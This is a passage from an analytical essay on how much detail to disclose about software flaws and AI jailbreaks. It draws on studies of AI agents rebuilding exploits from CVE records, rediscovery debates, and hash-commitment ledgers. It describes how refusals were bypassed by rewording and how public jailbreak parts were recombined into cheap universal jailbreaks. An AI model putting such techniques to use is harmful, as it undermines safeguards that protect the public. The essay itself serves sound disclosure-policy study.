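|---|---|---|---|
| Forty hours | 50 | 600 | 550 |
| Two hours, with AI | 500 | 600 | 100 |

In the second row, publishing the file does less harm only because 450 more people can manage without it. A finder who decides for this reason that she may as well publish should also conclude that the fix has become much more urgent.

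The model treats N as fixed, although a dramatic announcement can attract people who had never thought of attacking the product. It counts everyone who could attack, though many never will. It also assumes that attackers work alone, when any of them could post what they work out. At the same 1% risk per person as in the earlier example of leaks, the chance that at least one of the 50 capable attackers would post it is about 40%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. Once someone does, the attack takes everyone an hour, so withholding details often keeps them secret only for a while.

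The hardest number to find is c0, the attacker's cost without the detail. Researchers have started to measure something close to it for software by giving AI systems the public record of a flaw and asking them to write an exploit.

### Rebuilding software exploits from public records

In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4 against 15 known software flaws. The agents exploited 87% of the flaws when given the CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) cites the 87% figure as an early sign of what was possible.

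The experiment is mainly of historical interest now, because the sample was tiny and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, it suggests that a description (level 2) can save an attacker a lot of work by telling him what to look for. The agents may also have had more help than the description alone. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists web search among the agents' tools, so a description could have led an agent to fuller accounts online.

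*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, using a system called CVE-GENIE. It starts from a CVE record and collects the program's source code, any security advisory and the developer's patch. AI agents then install the vulnerable version, write an exploit, and write a separate check that the exploit works. Other agents review each step, partly to catch exploits that attack a mock-up instead of the real program.

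CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The flaws all became public after the training cutoffs of the models it used, so the models couldn't have memorised the exploits. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours each. In CVE-GENIE's trial runs, a successful reproduction took about 18 minutes. The comparison is loose because the Linux flaws were of a kind that is difficult for CVE-GENIE, but a fall from hours to minutes matches the assumption in the second row of the table.

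CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 flaws, including 231 that had no public proof of concept. Someone had withheld the exploit for these flaws or had never written one, and the system produced it anyway. About half of all the flaws in the test also lacked a proof of concept, so its absence doesn't seem to have hindered the system much.

The effect varied a lot by type of flaw, though. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run his code in other people's browsers, CVE-GENIE succeeded about 46% of the time with or without a published proof of concept. For flaws that expose private information, it succeeded on 15 of 20 with one and 5 of 23 without. These groups are small, and flaws with a published proof of concept may differ in other ways. CVE-GENIE also couldn't read proofs of concept published as images or videos. Still, a finder deciding whether to withhold an exploit could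 reasonably start by asking how standard the flaw is.

The 51% success rate could understate or overstate what attackers can do. Of the failures, 198 came from hitting the limit of 45 minutes or $5 per flaw, and a serious attacker could spend far more. Others came from trouble installing the software. The agents failed on every flaw in one popular discussion program because they couldn't open the website that hosted its installation guide. An attacker whose target is already running on the internet may not need to install anything.

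Reproducing a flaw in a laboratory is easier than using it against someone. One of the reproduced flaws only makes a program stop with an error, and real targets have defences that the test copies lacked. Success also depended heavily on the kind of software. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in programming libraries but only 6 of 34 in desktop applications.

Ullah and colleagues released the system and the data on the flaws it had reproduced, which other researchers can now use to test defences. But the release also means that a finder who withholds an exploit can't count on it staying private, because someone else may generate it along with hundreds of others and publish them all.

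### How much the patch gives away

Even if the finder publishes nothing, attackers can learn what was wrong from the developer's fix. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues automated the step from patch to exploit by comparing programs before and after an update. This is easier with open-source software, because anyone can read the changed lines.

Ullah and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of public information helps. They took 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE had reproduced reliably with all the available information, removed some of that information, and gave CVE-GENIE three tries at each flaw.

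| Information available | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Description, patch and advisory with a proof of concept | 15 of 15 |
| Description and patch | 11 of 15 |
| Description and advisory, without the patch | 10 of 15 |
| Description only | 9 of 15 |

The patch helped CVE-GENIE about as much as an advisory that included a proof of concept. It showed the agents which files to examine, and without it they sometimes used up their budget exploring unrelated code. The test covered only 15 flaws, so a difference of one or two means little, and Ullah and colleagues deliberately chose easy cases. The test shows that removing information hurts the agents' performance, but 60% is not a good estimate of how often a description would be enough in general.

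In one case the patch revealed nearly everything, because the developer had included an automatic test to make sure the flaw never returned, and it closely resembled the published proof of concept. Using the patch and the description, CVE-GENIE built an exploit in nine minutes for $0.67. With only the description, it needed 20 minutes and $4.50 over two runs. Even the higher cost would deter hardly anyone who wants to attack a company.

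A finder and a developer should agree on the level of detail, because leaving the working attack out of the finder's report achieves little if the developer's test file contains it. The usual wait between releasing a patch and publishing full technical details depends on attackers needing longer to read the patch than users need to install it.

### The experiments of 2026

Later studies vary the information given to attackers in other ways. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The agents knew each flaw's type and location in the code, and could read the source code and send requests to a running copy of the application. They had no written description, patch or published exploit. They successfully exploited 30% of the flaws in five attempts, compared with 10% for existing tools that had only the running copy.

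A file name and a range of line numbers would fit in one sentence of an advisory, and they seem to have helped the agents quite a lot in this experiment. But a simpler agent with the same information succeeded on 17.5% of the flaws, so a good part of the gain came from how Sajadi and colleagues organised the work. They had also found the locations by hand, using patches, advisories and public exploits, so the agents had more precise locations than a vague advisory would give. Even so, the agents failed on 28 of the 40 flaws.

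Sajadi and colleagues also describe a case with no disclosure, not even at level 1. A developer had fixed a flaw without telling anyone, but AXE built a working exploit for it, starting from an ordinary code scanner's warning. The developer's silence didn't protect users who were still running the old version.

Shaikh avoided the installation problem by having AI agents write a small test application around each vulnerable package. This system, FORGE, at least triggered 409 of 603 flaws from the CVE-GENIE collection (68%), for $1.50 each. FORGE nearly always succeeded once the test application was working, which suggests that installing old software was a major obstacle for CVE-GENIE. But FORGE designed the applications to make the flaws reachable, and triggering a flaw is the lowest of its three levels of success. It could also consult databases of known exploits. The result is therefore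 better evidence of how cheap this work has become than of how well withholding details works.

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published the most direct study of the effect of detail. They asked 17 models to draft exploits for 68 known flaws, giving them six levels of information (different from the six-level scale for disclosures). The lowest level included only the CVE description. Higher levels added the CVE number, then technical data from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, security advisories, and related material from GitHub, the code-sharing site. Scores rose substantially when the models received the database entry, and changed much less after that.

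If this holds generally, leaving a few paragraphs out of an advisory achieves little once the basic public record exists. But the study is weaker evidence than it sounds. Another AI model scored the drafts by comparing them with published exploits, and nobody ran the drafts. Seven of the 26 points were for things an attacker doesn't care about, such as documentation and avoiding side effects. The models may also have seen the published exploits during training. Every level included the description, so the study can't show what withholding it would do.

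Safeguards on the models could make attackers' work harder, but perhaps not by much. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits. Later models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused fewer than 10% after minor changes to the wording. Attackers can also run a smaller model on their own computers. Chen and colleagues trained one that got noticeably better at drafting exploits for the more complex of their two types of flaw, but worse at the simpler type.

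Some targets are still expensive to exploit. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on hundreds of attempts to exploit flaws its model had found in Firefox, and only two worked. For an ordinary flaw in an open-source library, a finder should probably assume that anyone can rebuild the exploit for a few dollars. But withholding an exploit for a well-defended browser could still stop most people who want to use it.

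### Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

These experiments show what attackers could do, but researchers have to look at records of real attacks to find out what attackers actually do. Those records are hard to interpret.

Many security teams use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Shaikh notes that one of its main inputs is whether exploit code exists, along with facts such as the flaw's age, type and vendor. Flaws with published exploit code therefore tend to be attacked more often.

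A link between published exploit code and attacks doesn't show that the code caused the attacks. People write exploits for easily exploited flaws in popular products, and criminals prefer the same flaws. Adjusting for the vendor and the type of flaw would only partly correct for this, because two flaws of the same type from the same vendor can differ greatly in how useful they are to a criminal. Sometimes the attacks come first, and researchers publish code after studying them. EPSS also doesn't check whether the code works.

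Published code can also make attacks easier to detect. Defenders use exploits to write detection rules, and FORGE does this automatically. If a company starts detecting an attack the week after someone publishes the code, recorded attacks will rise even if the real number stays the same.

Some evidence suggests that attackers often don't wait for public information. Shaikh cites research that found EPSS scores were frequently low or missing when serious flaws entered the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. This evidence is weak, since a score can be low for reasons unrelated to exploit code.

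Project Zero says opportunistic attacks were much the same whether it published before or after a patch. That doesn't settle the matter either, because Project Zero released its demonstration code in both cases. The comparison can't show what would have happened if the code had stayed private.

Published code seems very likely to help some people who couldn't have written it. We don't know how many of them go on to attack someone, compared with the number of attackers who would have managed without it, and EPSS wasn't designed to measure this.

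### When several people find the same flaw

An attacker who finds the flaw himself doesn't need to work out what a disclosure left out. In April 2026, open-source software maintainers began to argue on oss-security, a public mailing list, about whether AI had made finding flaws this way so common that keeping them private was pointless.

Stanley (2026) opened the discussion in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, when his projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI models. He worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so one person's private finding might turn up in another's results. He was tempted to treat any flaw found with AI as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo (an agreement to keep them private for a time). He also thought people working under an embargo shouldn't use AI to write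 the patch or advisory.

Greg Dahlman replied that training was probably not the main danger. The list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, and training a large model takes far longer. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main danger. He was more worried about AI coding tools that can read a user's files without asking.

The discussion then moved from leaks to rediscovery. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that anyone who asks an AI model a similar question will get a similar answer, so maintainers should treat flaws found this way as already public. Others had seen signs of this in their own work:

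- Clemens Lang, of the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups were sending in the same flaws during the embargo.
- Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicates within the few days it took to get a fix accepted.
- Douglas Bagnall estimated that more than one person reported "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program.

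Not everyone agreed. ROI AI, which uses AI to find flaws, had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and said nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. Lucas Holt pointed out that even if an AI model could find a flaw in a small project, somebody would still have to look for it. He didn't expect 90 days' notice but wanted at least a few days so he could test a fix before releasing it.

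Dahlman's most useful suggestion was to ask how much the discovery cost. If someone found a flaw with a small, free AI model on a home computer, thousands of others could do the same. If Anthropic found it by spending tens of thousands of dollars, rediscovery is much less likely. This applies the cost model to finding the flaw instead of building the exploit. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel, disagreed about how much the choice of AI model matters. He argued that a determined person can run a small one several times and find the same flaw more slowly.

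Duplicate reports are good evidence that rediscovery is common in some well-known projects, but they don't give a rate that applies elsewhere. The evidence comes from busy maintainers' impressions, not from counts in a study. Honest researchers concentrate on famous projects, where a finding earns them credit, so a small project may go years without a duplicate report. Duplicate reports also leave out everyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret, including the attackers who matter most.

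In their guidance, *security bugs*, the Linux kernel developers now tell people who find a bug with AI's help to treat it as public, because several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. But the developers ask reporters not to publish a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug. Reporters should instead say that they have one and let maintainers ask for it privately.

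Withholding the exploit code from a public bug report makes sense if finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate tasks. The report removes the first task for everyone, but attackers without the code must still do whatever remains of the second. CVE-GENIE suggests that this sometimes takes only a few dollars and a few minutes. But if the fix arrives within days, even a short delay protects some people, and the maintainers lose nothing because they can get the code by email. The kernel's earlier guidance, *Security bugs*, had a similar rule for private reports, under which the team wouldn't release a working exploit without the reporter's consent unless it was already public.

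Tarreau has made a similar choice for his own fixes. Instead of waiting for an embargo to end, he now removes unneeded details from the notes that accompany a fix and releases the fix. He thinks waiting leaves users exposed, because anyone might find the same problem. Attackers can still read the changed code, but they first have to notice that it concerns security.

Bagnall made the best argument for keeping some coordination. AI also makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so everyone who distributes the software needs to release the fix at about the same time. If one distributor releases it early, attackers can use it to target the other distributors' customers. He thought the answer might depend on how people install updates. Some of his colleagues plan upgrades to large cloud systems as a full-time job, while their own computers update small programs without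 them noticing.

### How hard is it to find another jailbreak?

There is less evidence about rebuilding jailbreaks. Someone independently produced a version of the jailbreak Barton-Cooper withheld, which shows that it can happen, but not how often. The best evidence on cost comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in California, which measured how cheaply someone could find a new jailbreak without seeing anyone's private prompt.

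*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models, for which researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and wrote software to recombine them. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, they collected public jailbreaks, added a few of their own, and tested about 1,500 combinations. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They also estimated what an attacker using the same software would pay to find one.

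| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI says that "some" of the successful jailbreaks used parts from public forums and code sites, which a person could find in about fifteen minutes. People sometimes summarise the result as showing that public techniques were enough to defeat two of the four models, which is broadly right but goes further than FAR.AI's claim.

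The cost estimates also assume that an attacker has already built or obtained the software. For a skilled attacker, though, the estimates may be too high. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also left some attacks out of the test, and attackers who adjust a prompt after each refusal could do better than software that only recombines old tricks. The $14,000 figure is an estimate for this method only, so other kinds of attack may cost less against the two strongest models.

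Grok 4.5 had resisted Barton-Cooper's jailbreak almost completely, but a model that blocks one private prompt can evidently still be jailbroken by many others. Keeping that prompt secret therefore did little to protect Grok 4.5. Publishing it would have mattered more for the older models on which it still worked.

Someone who found a jailbreak that defeats Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would have much more reason to withhold it, because finding one appears to cost thousands of dollars at least, while using a published one costs almost nothing. But withholding it protects less if Grok 4.5 gives equally good help with the same request, since an attacker can use that instead. Withholding the jailbreak therefore protects most when the better-defended model is also the more capable one.

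Effort deters attackers as well as price, even for the weaker models. Many people who would paste a prompt into a chatbot out of curiosity or spite wouldn't set up testing software, even if it cost only $58 to run. In the cost model, S falls steeply as soon as an attack takes any effort. Publishing a jailbreak for a weak model could therefore add a lot of attackers, though mostly ones with little skill or persistence. They could do real harm by asking for a convincing scam email, but would be much less likely to succeed in making a weapon from long instructions.

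### Measurements that would help

In the most useful experiment for software, researchers would give the same flaws to people of varying skill, all using current AI tools. Each person would receive a randomly chosen level of detail, from a description to a redacted example, and the researchers would record how long each took to get an exploit working against the original program. They could then estimate c0 for each level of detail, and how quickly people give up. Researchers could test jailbreaks the same way on an isolated copy of a model. If most participants rebuilt the attack in an afternoon from a description alone, there would be little reason to restrict the working version.

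To learn whether publishing exploit code increases attacks, an organisation that handles many flaws could vary the publication date at random. It might release some exploits 30 days after the patch and others after 90, both within the range that existing policies allow. Security firms would need the same detection rules for every flaw before day 30, so that publication didn't change how many attacks they noticed. If attacks rose at day 30 only for the flaws whose exploits had just been released, the code would be the likely cause.

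Rediscovery would be easier to measure. Maintainers could record the date, tool and approximate cost behind each report, including duplicates, which would answer Dahlman's question with numbers. AI companies are even better placed to measure rediscovery of jailbreaks. A company that has received a withheld prompt in a private report could search its past conversations for similar prompts, count the accounts that had already used them, and repeat the search after the finder publishes her description. The search would miss people who use downloaded models, and the company would have to protect its customers' privacy. But if 200 accounts had been using the same trick before the report arrived, the finder would know that it wasn't secret when she reported it.

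## Can a finding be checked and used without the full detail?

Readers can't run an attack that the researcher withholds, but many don't need to. Some want to act on the finding and others want to confirm that it is true, which can take very different amounts of detail. A firm that uses Deskhand can act on a description alone, and if the researcher is wrong, it has wasted only some staff time. A university group that builds on her result could waste a year if the result is false.

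### What four kinds of reader need

| Reader | Enough to act | Enough to confirm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Mechanism and working attack (levels 3 and 5), in private | Working attack (level 5) | Fairly good |
| A company running the model | Description (level 2) with advice; mechanism (level 3) if it runs its own copy | The developer's public confirmation | Mostly reasoning |
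| A rival developer | Mechanism and working attack (levels 3 and 5), in private | The same | One relevant experiment |
| An academic reviewer | Redacted example (level 4) with full methods, to judge the argument | Working attack (level 5), in confidence | One well-documented case |

Developers' needs are the best documented. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer can verify it immediately. AI companies also ask for reports they can reproduce. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic tells people reporting jailbreaks to include enough detail for it to replicate the problem, and a version of its bug-bounty rules posted on HackerOne excludes reports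 from rewards if they lack the detail needed to reproduce the finding.

Project Zero also thinks a finder must write a good report before holding a vendor to a deadline. It has just dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a fix. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the new policy assumes that reports meet the team's standards for reproducibility and impact, and the team accepts that vendors can treat weaker reports differently.

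A company that uses a model through the developer's website or programming interface can only restrict what the model reads and does, because it can't repair the model itself. A description of the flaw with some advice is usually enough for that. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has to build its own filters, so it needs to know how the attack works. Either company can often take the developer's advisory as confirmation that the flaw is real, because developers have little reason to admit to flaws that don't exist. If the developer denies the flaw or says nothing, the company may want to run the attack on a test copy.

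It is harder for a rival developer to find out whether its own model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper's prompt worked unchanged on three of four leading models, so trying the exact prompt can be a quick test. But if the prompt fails, the model may still have the weakness. Lempinen and colleagues tried a published jailbreak that worked far more often once a second model adapted its wording. A rival therefore also needs enough explanation to adapt the prompt.

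Academic reviewers can judge a paper's reasoning from redacted examples, but they can't tell whether the researchers scored the answers correctly or left out failures. The peer reviewers of the protein-screening paper had read the argument for secrecy and still wanted more detail, though that is only one case.

### How a hash commitment works

A finder can show that she hasn't changed her account since a certain date without revealing any of it. She uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two documents with the same code. Deskhand's researcher would do this:

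1. She writes her report, *m*, and saves the exact file.
2. She generates a long random string, *r*, and keeps it private.
3. She joins the two and computes the hash, *h* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
4. She publishes *h* somewhere that records the date independently, such as the archive of a public mailing list.
5. When she is ready, she publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can compute H(*r* ‖ *m*) and check that it equals *h*.

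The random string protects short reports from guessing. Suppose her report is just "Deskhand obeys text hidden in invoices" and she hashes that sentence alone. An attacker who knows she studies office assistants could list 200 products, 50 kinds of weakness and 20 wordings of each combination, and a laptop could hash the resulting 200,000 sentences within seconds. If one of the codes matched hers, he would know what she had found, and her commitment (level 0) would have become a description (level 2).

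If she adds a random string of 128 bits, he has to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings for each sentence he guesses. At a trillion tries a second, that would take roughly 10¹⁹ years. A long report is much harder to guess than a sentence, but adding the string takes almost no effort.

The commitment proves only that this exact document existed when she published the hash. It doesn't show that:

- the flaw is real, since she could hash an invented report just as easily
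- the flaw is severe, since the report contains only her own opinion of that
- the report is complete, since she could have left out a failed test or a second affected product

She could also commit to ten contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Readers can guard against this only if they can see all her commitments and she has to account for the ones she never reveals.

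### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hash commitments for flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Each entry covers one finding and gains detail in stages.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
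| When the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug, with a link to a page about the finding |

For most of this time, the ledger gives less information than Project Zero's early notices because it doesn't name the product. Users can learn that someone rated a flaw as critical, but not whether the flaw is in software they use. The first two stages therefore help people who want to check on Anthropic, but users have nothing to act on until the last stage.

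Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed document: the project, the location of the flaw, a description, technical details, reproduction steps and the severity ratings at the time. Anthropic specifies the format down to the spaces, because a stray one would change the hash. The list doesn't mention a random string, but guessing a complete document would still be very hard, because an outsider would have to reproduce several paragraphs word for word, along with an identifier that stays secret until the window closes. Sparse entries would be easier to guess, and Anthropic leaves a field empty if it didn't know the information or chose not to commit to it.

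A reader checks a revealed finding by downloading the document and computing its hash, so the reader receives everything in the document, including the reproduction steps. Anthropic's disclosure policy is unclear about whether the "details" published first include the mechanism (level 3), but Anthropic can't let anyone verify an entry without publishing whatever technical details it contains. The exploit file is an exception because the document includes only its hash. Anthropic can therefore publish the document, withhold the exploit, and still let someone who later receives the exploit confirm that it is the original.

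A researcher can use the same method to reveal each level of detail separately. Deskhand's researcher could hash her description, her explanation and her invoice file separately, each with its own random string, and then publish a single hash of the three resulting codes. In May she would reveal the description and its random string, along with the other two codes. Readers could confirm that the description was part of her original commitment without learning anything about the rest. She could reveal the explanation a month later and never publish the invoice file. This takes only slightly more work than a single hash, and it would suit jailbreaks because a finder may never want to publish the prompt.

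The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and says it can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash, so outsiders can rely only on the day the hash appeared in public. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic had not updated the ledger between its launch on 22 May and a bulk update shortly before his September post. For a commitment dated in June, the ledger's history therefore shows only that Anthropic published it sometime that summer. He also found that the dates given for findings becoming public didn't match the days they actually appeared. Posting each day's new hashes to an outside archive would fix this without revealing anything about the flaws.

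Anthropic has dealt better with selective revealing. It says it never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, and it marks corrections openly. But when it withdraws an entry before revealing it, or marks it as a duplicate, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can't check whether the finding was really a mistake or a duplicate.

### What the numbers show, and the overdue findings

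On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. These were still the latest figures on 21 November. Of the reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without the usual check by an outside firm, so some may be false alarms.

Garrity's breakdown of the ledger's entries appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

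| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not shown as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Shown as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

His counts of 4,866 reported entries and 217 fixed ones add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total for reported findings. But Anthropic counts 629 fixes. This may be partly because a fixed flaw could remain unrevealed between its patch and full publication, but an outsider can't tell which of the 4,866 entries have patches, and so can't check Anthropic's figure from the ledger alone.

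In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed, and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. He called the next month "the real test" of whether Anthropic would follow its policy. Anthropic didn't update the ledger during that month. By September the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, and by November it listed only 15 more.

Some findings were still overdue in mid-November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days before publishing, on its dashboard, high- and critical-severity bugs that had passed the 90-day deadline. The number of these bugs is unclear. The extra time may well have helped overworked volunteers, but it also shows that a hash commitment doesn't bind anyone to a publication date. Anthropic could make the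 deadline easier to check by showing when it sent each report. Its description of the ledger lists the commitment and discovery dates for unrevealed findings, but not the report date, which starts the 90 days.

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with its models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was finding many flaws but maintainers had patched almost none, and that the company withheld the details and just said "trust us". The ledger partly addresses his complaint, because Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding after committing to it. But he also disputed the claim that Anthropic's model finds flaws better than other models do. Hashes can't settle that dispute, which would require running several models on the same software and comparing the results.

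Patches and advisories from maintainers are better evidence that the flaws are real than confirmations from Anthropic's reviewers, because maintainers don't work for Anthropic. Anthropic also calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. By November, its findings had 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some had both. A reader can use this evidence without seeing an exploit. Jailbreaks rarely leave a comparable public record, since a developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

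### When other researchers can't rerun the attack

Science depends on others being able to check results, and withholding the prompts makes this harder. Suppose a paper reports that a secret jailbreak succeeded on 62% of requests. Readers can't look for answers that the researchers wrongly scored as harmful, or find out whether the researchers tried 50 prompts and reported the best one. They also can't test a new defence against the same attack, so two defence papers that use different secret prompts are hard to compare.

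Scoring errors troubled even Maple and colleagues, who had all the prompts and answers for their benchmark. A reader who has neither can only guess how large the errors are.

There is little direct evidence on how often jailbreak results can be reproduced. The experiment by Lempinen and colleagues is probably the closest, and it suggests that publishing the exact prompts doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the result. However, the jailbreak they tested took several messages, and a single prompt should be easier to repeat.

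Findings are also hard to check because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works on 30% of tries, a reviewer who runs it five times has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing it fail every time. Owiredu-Ashley ran each test only once, so even with all his prompts, a reviewer who got a different result couldn't be sure it contradicted his. Reporting the number of runs and failures for each test would help reviewers a lot without helping attackers much.

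Hosted models also change. If a model that Barton-Cooper's prompt worked on is no longer available, publishing the prompt won't let anyone repeat the test. Researchers can avoid this by including at least one downloadable model in their tests, because reviewers can keep the same version for years.

Withholding prompts causes a real loss, but a smaller one than it first appears, especially if researchers seldom check each other's main claims, as Navaie's small sample of alignment papers suggests. Still, publishing the attack makes it possible to check the result, and an error that nobody looks for now could matter a great deal when someone relies on that result later.

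Another team could instead build its own version from the description. For adversarial poetry, a second group could easily write 20 new poems, test them on the same models and compare the success rates. This would show whether verse gets past safeguards in general, but not whether the original researchers scored their own poems correctly. Likewise, the independently built version of Barton-Cooper's jailbreak supports his general claim but doesn't confirm any of his percentages.

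A description that lets honest researchers rebuild an attack also lets attackers rebuild it, so withholding the prompt offers the least protection when the attack is easiest to replicate independently. Few academic groups will try to replicate an attack that would take experts weeks to rebuild, so confidential review is more realistic in those cases.

In confidential review, a trusted outsider receives the working attack, runs it and reports whether the claim holds. Anthropic does this for software flaws. By 2 November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as valid. Help Net Security reports that penetration testers also assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's free scanning service. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one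 was invalid.

Maintainers have been less impressed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, had analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. One project isn't enough to establish a general error rate, and his figure and Anthropic's partly measure different things. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it because the problem is outside what the project tries to protect against. A maintainer could reasonably say that such a finding isn't a vulnerability.

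The reviewers' severity ratings were also close to Claude's. Of the 1,868 findings that both had rated, Claude called 1,430 critical or high, and the firms called 1,411 that. Garrity found a much bigger difference on findings that maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of those critical or high, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The samples differ, so this doesn't show that the firms were wrong. But it suggests that a reviewer can confirm that an attack runs and still misjudge how much it matters to the people who know the product. The firms also work for Anthropic, and readers can't see the reports they rejected.

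A journal could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the reviewer itself, and ask for someone who knows the product as well as someone who knows the attack. The reviewer should publish the model version, the date, the number of attempts and successes, and a hash of the file containing the attack. If the authors published a commitment to that file before the review, readers could confirm that the reviewer tested the same attack the paper describes. A second reviewer could later ask for the file, compare the hash and repeat the test without the prompt becoming public.

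## What to publish when there is no complete fix

Most disclosure timetables let a finder publish more once users have had time to install a patch. This makes sense if the developer can produce a fix, the fix stops the attack and not just the finder's demonstration of it, and nearly everyone at risk receives the fix. Together, these conditions might be called the patch assumption.

In ordinary software, a fix usually exists by the time the public hears of a flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) looked at 26,803 CVE records with patches on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the developer had committed the fix before the record came out, with a median gap of 18 days. Unfixed flaws were unlikely to be in that sample, so the share across all flaws is probably lower.

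The rest of the assumption is less reliable, even for software. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, found 94 advisories whose demonstration attack still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of these advisories may give the wrong version number. But the attack also worked on the latest release of two packages, each downloaded hundreds of thousands of times a week. The researchers are withholding the packages' names and the exploits until someone corrects the advisories, which is sensible when a patch doesn't work.

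Such gaps can last for years. *P2Patch* (2026) tested official fixes and found holes that remained. Developers had closed some of them a median of just over two years later, and nine were still open. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and repaired the same software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. Those rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't independent tests of a patch.

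Good patches can also be slow to arrive. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked how long fixes to the Linux kernel took to reach Android. It examined 201 pairings of a flaw with a monthly version of Android's shared kernel, and in 39% of them the fix was still missing after 30 days. For Pixel phones, it was missing in all eight pairings studied, though that is a tiny sample.

The assumption that a patch will fix a vulnerability is only roughly true of software, and even less true of AI models. A fix may block one prompt but miss its variants, the same attack may work on other developers' models, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

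### Why publication might help attackers more in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from software security without checking that the reasons for those views still applied to AI. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse.

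1. Publishing research that people could misuse helps both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on who gains more.
2. Attackers gain if they can use the knowledge but could not have obtained it otherwise. The biggest gains go to people skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Ready-made code extends the gains to people with less skill.
3. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, a good defence exists, and they can spread it cheaply.
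4. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully resolves the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publication tells them less.
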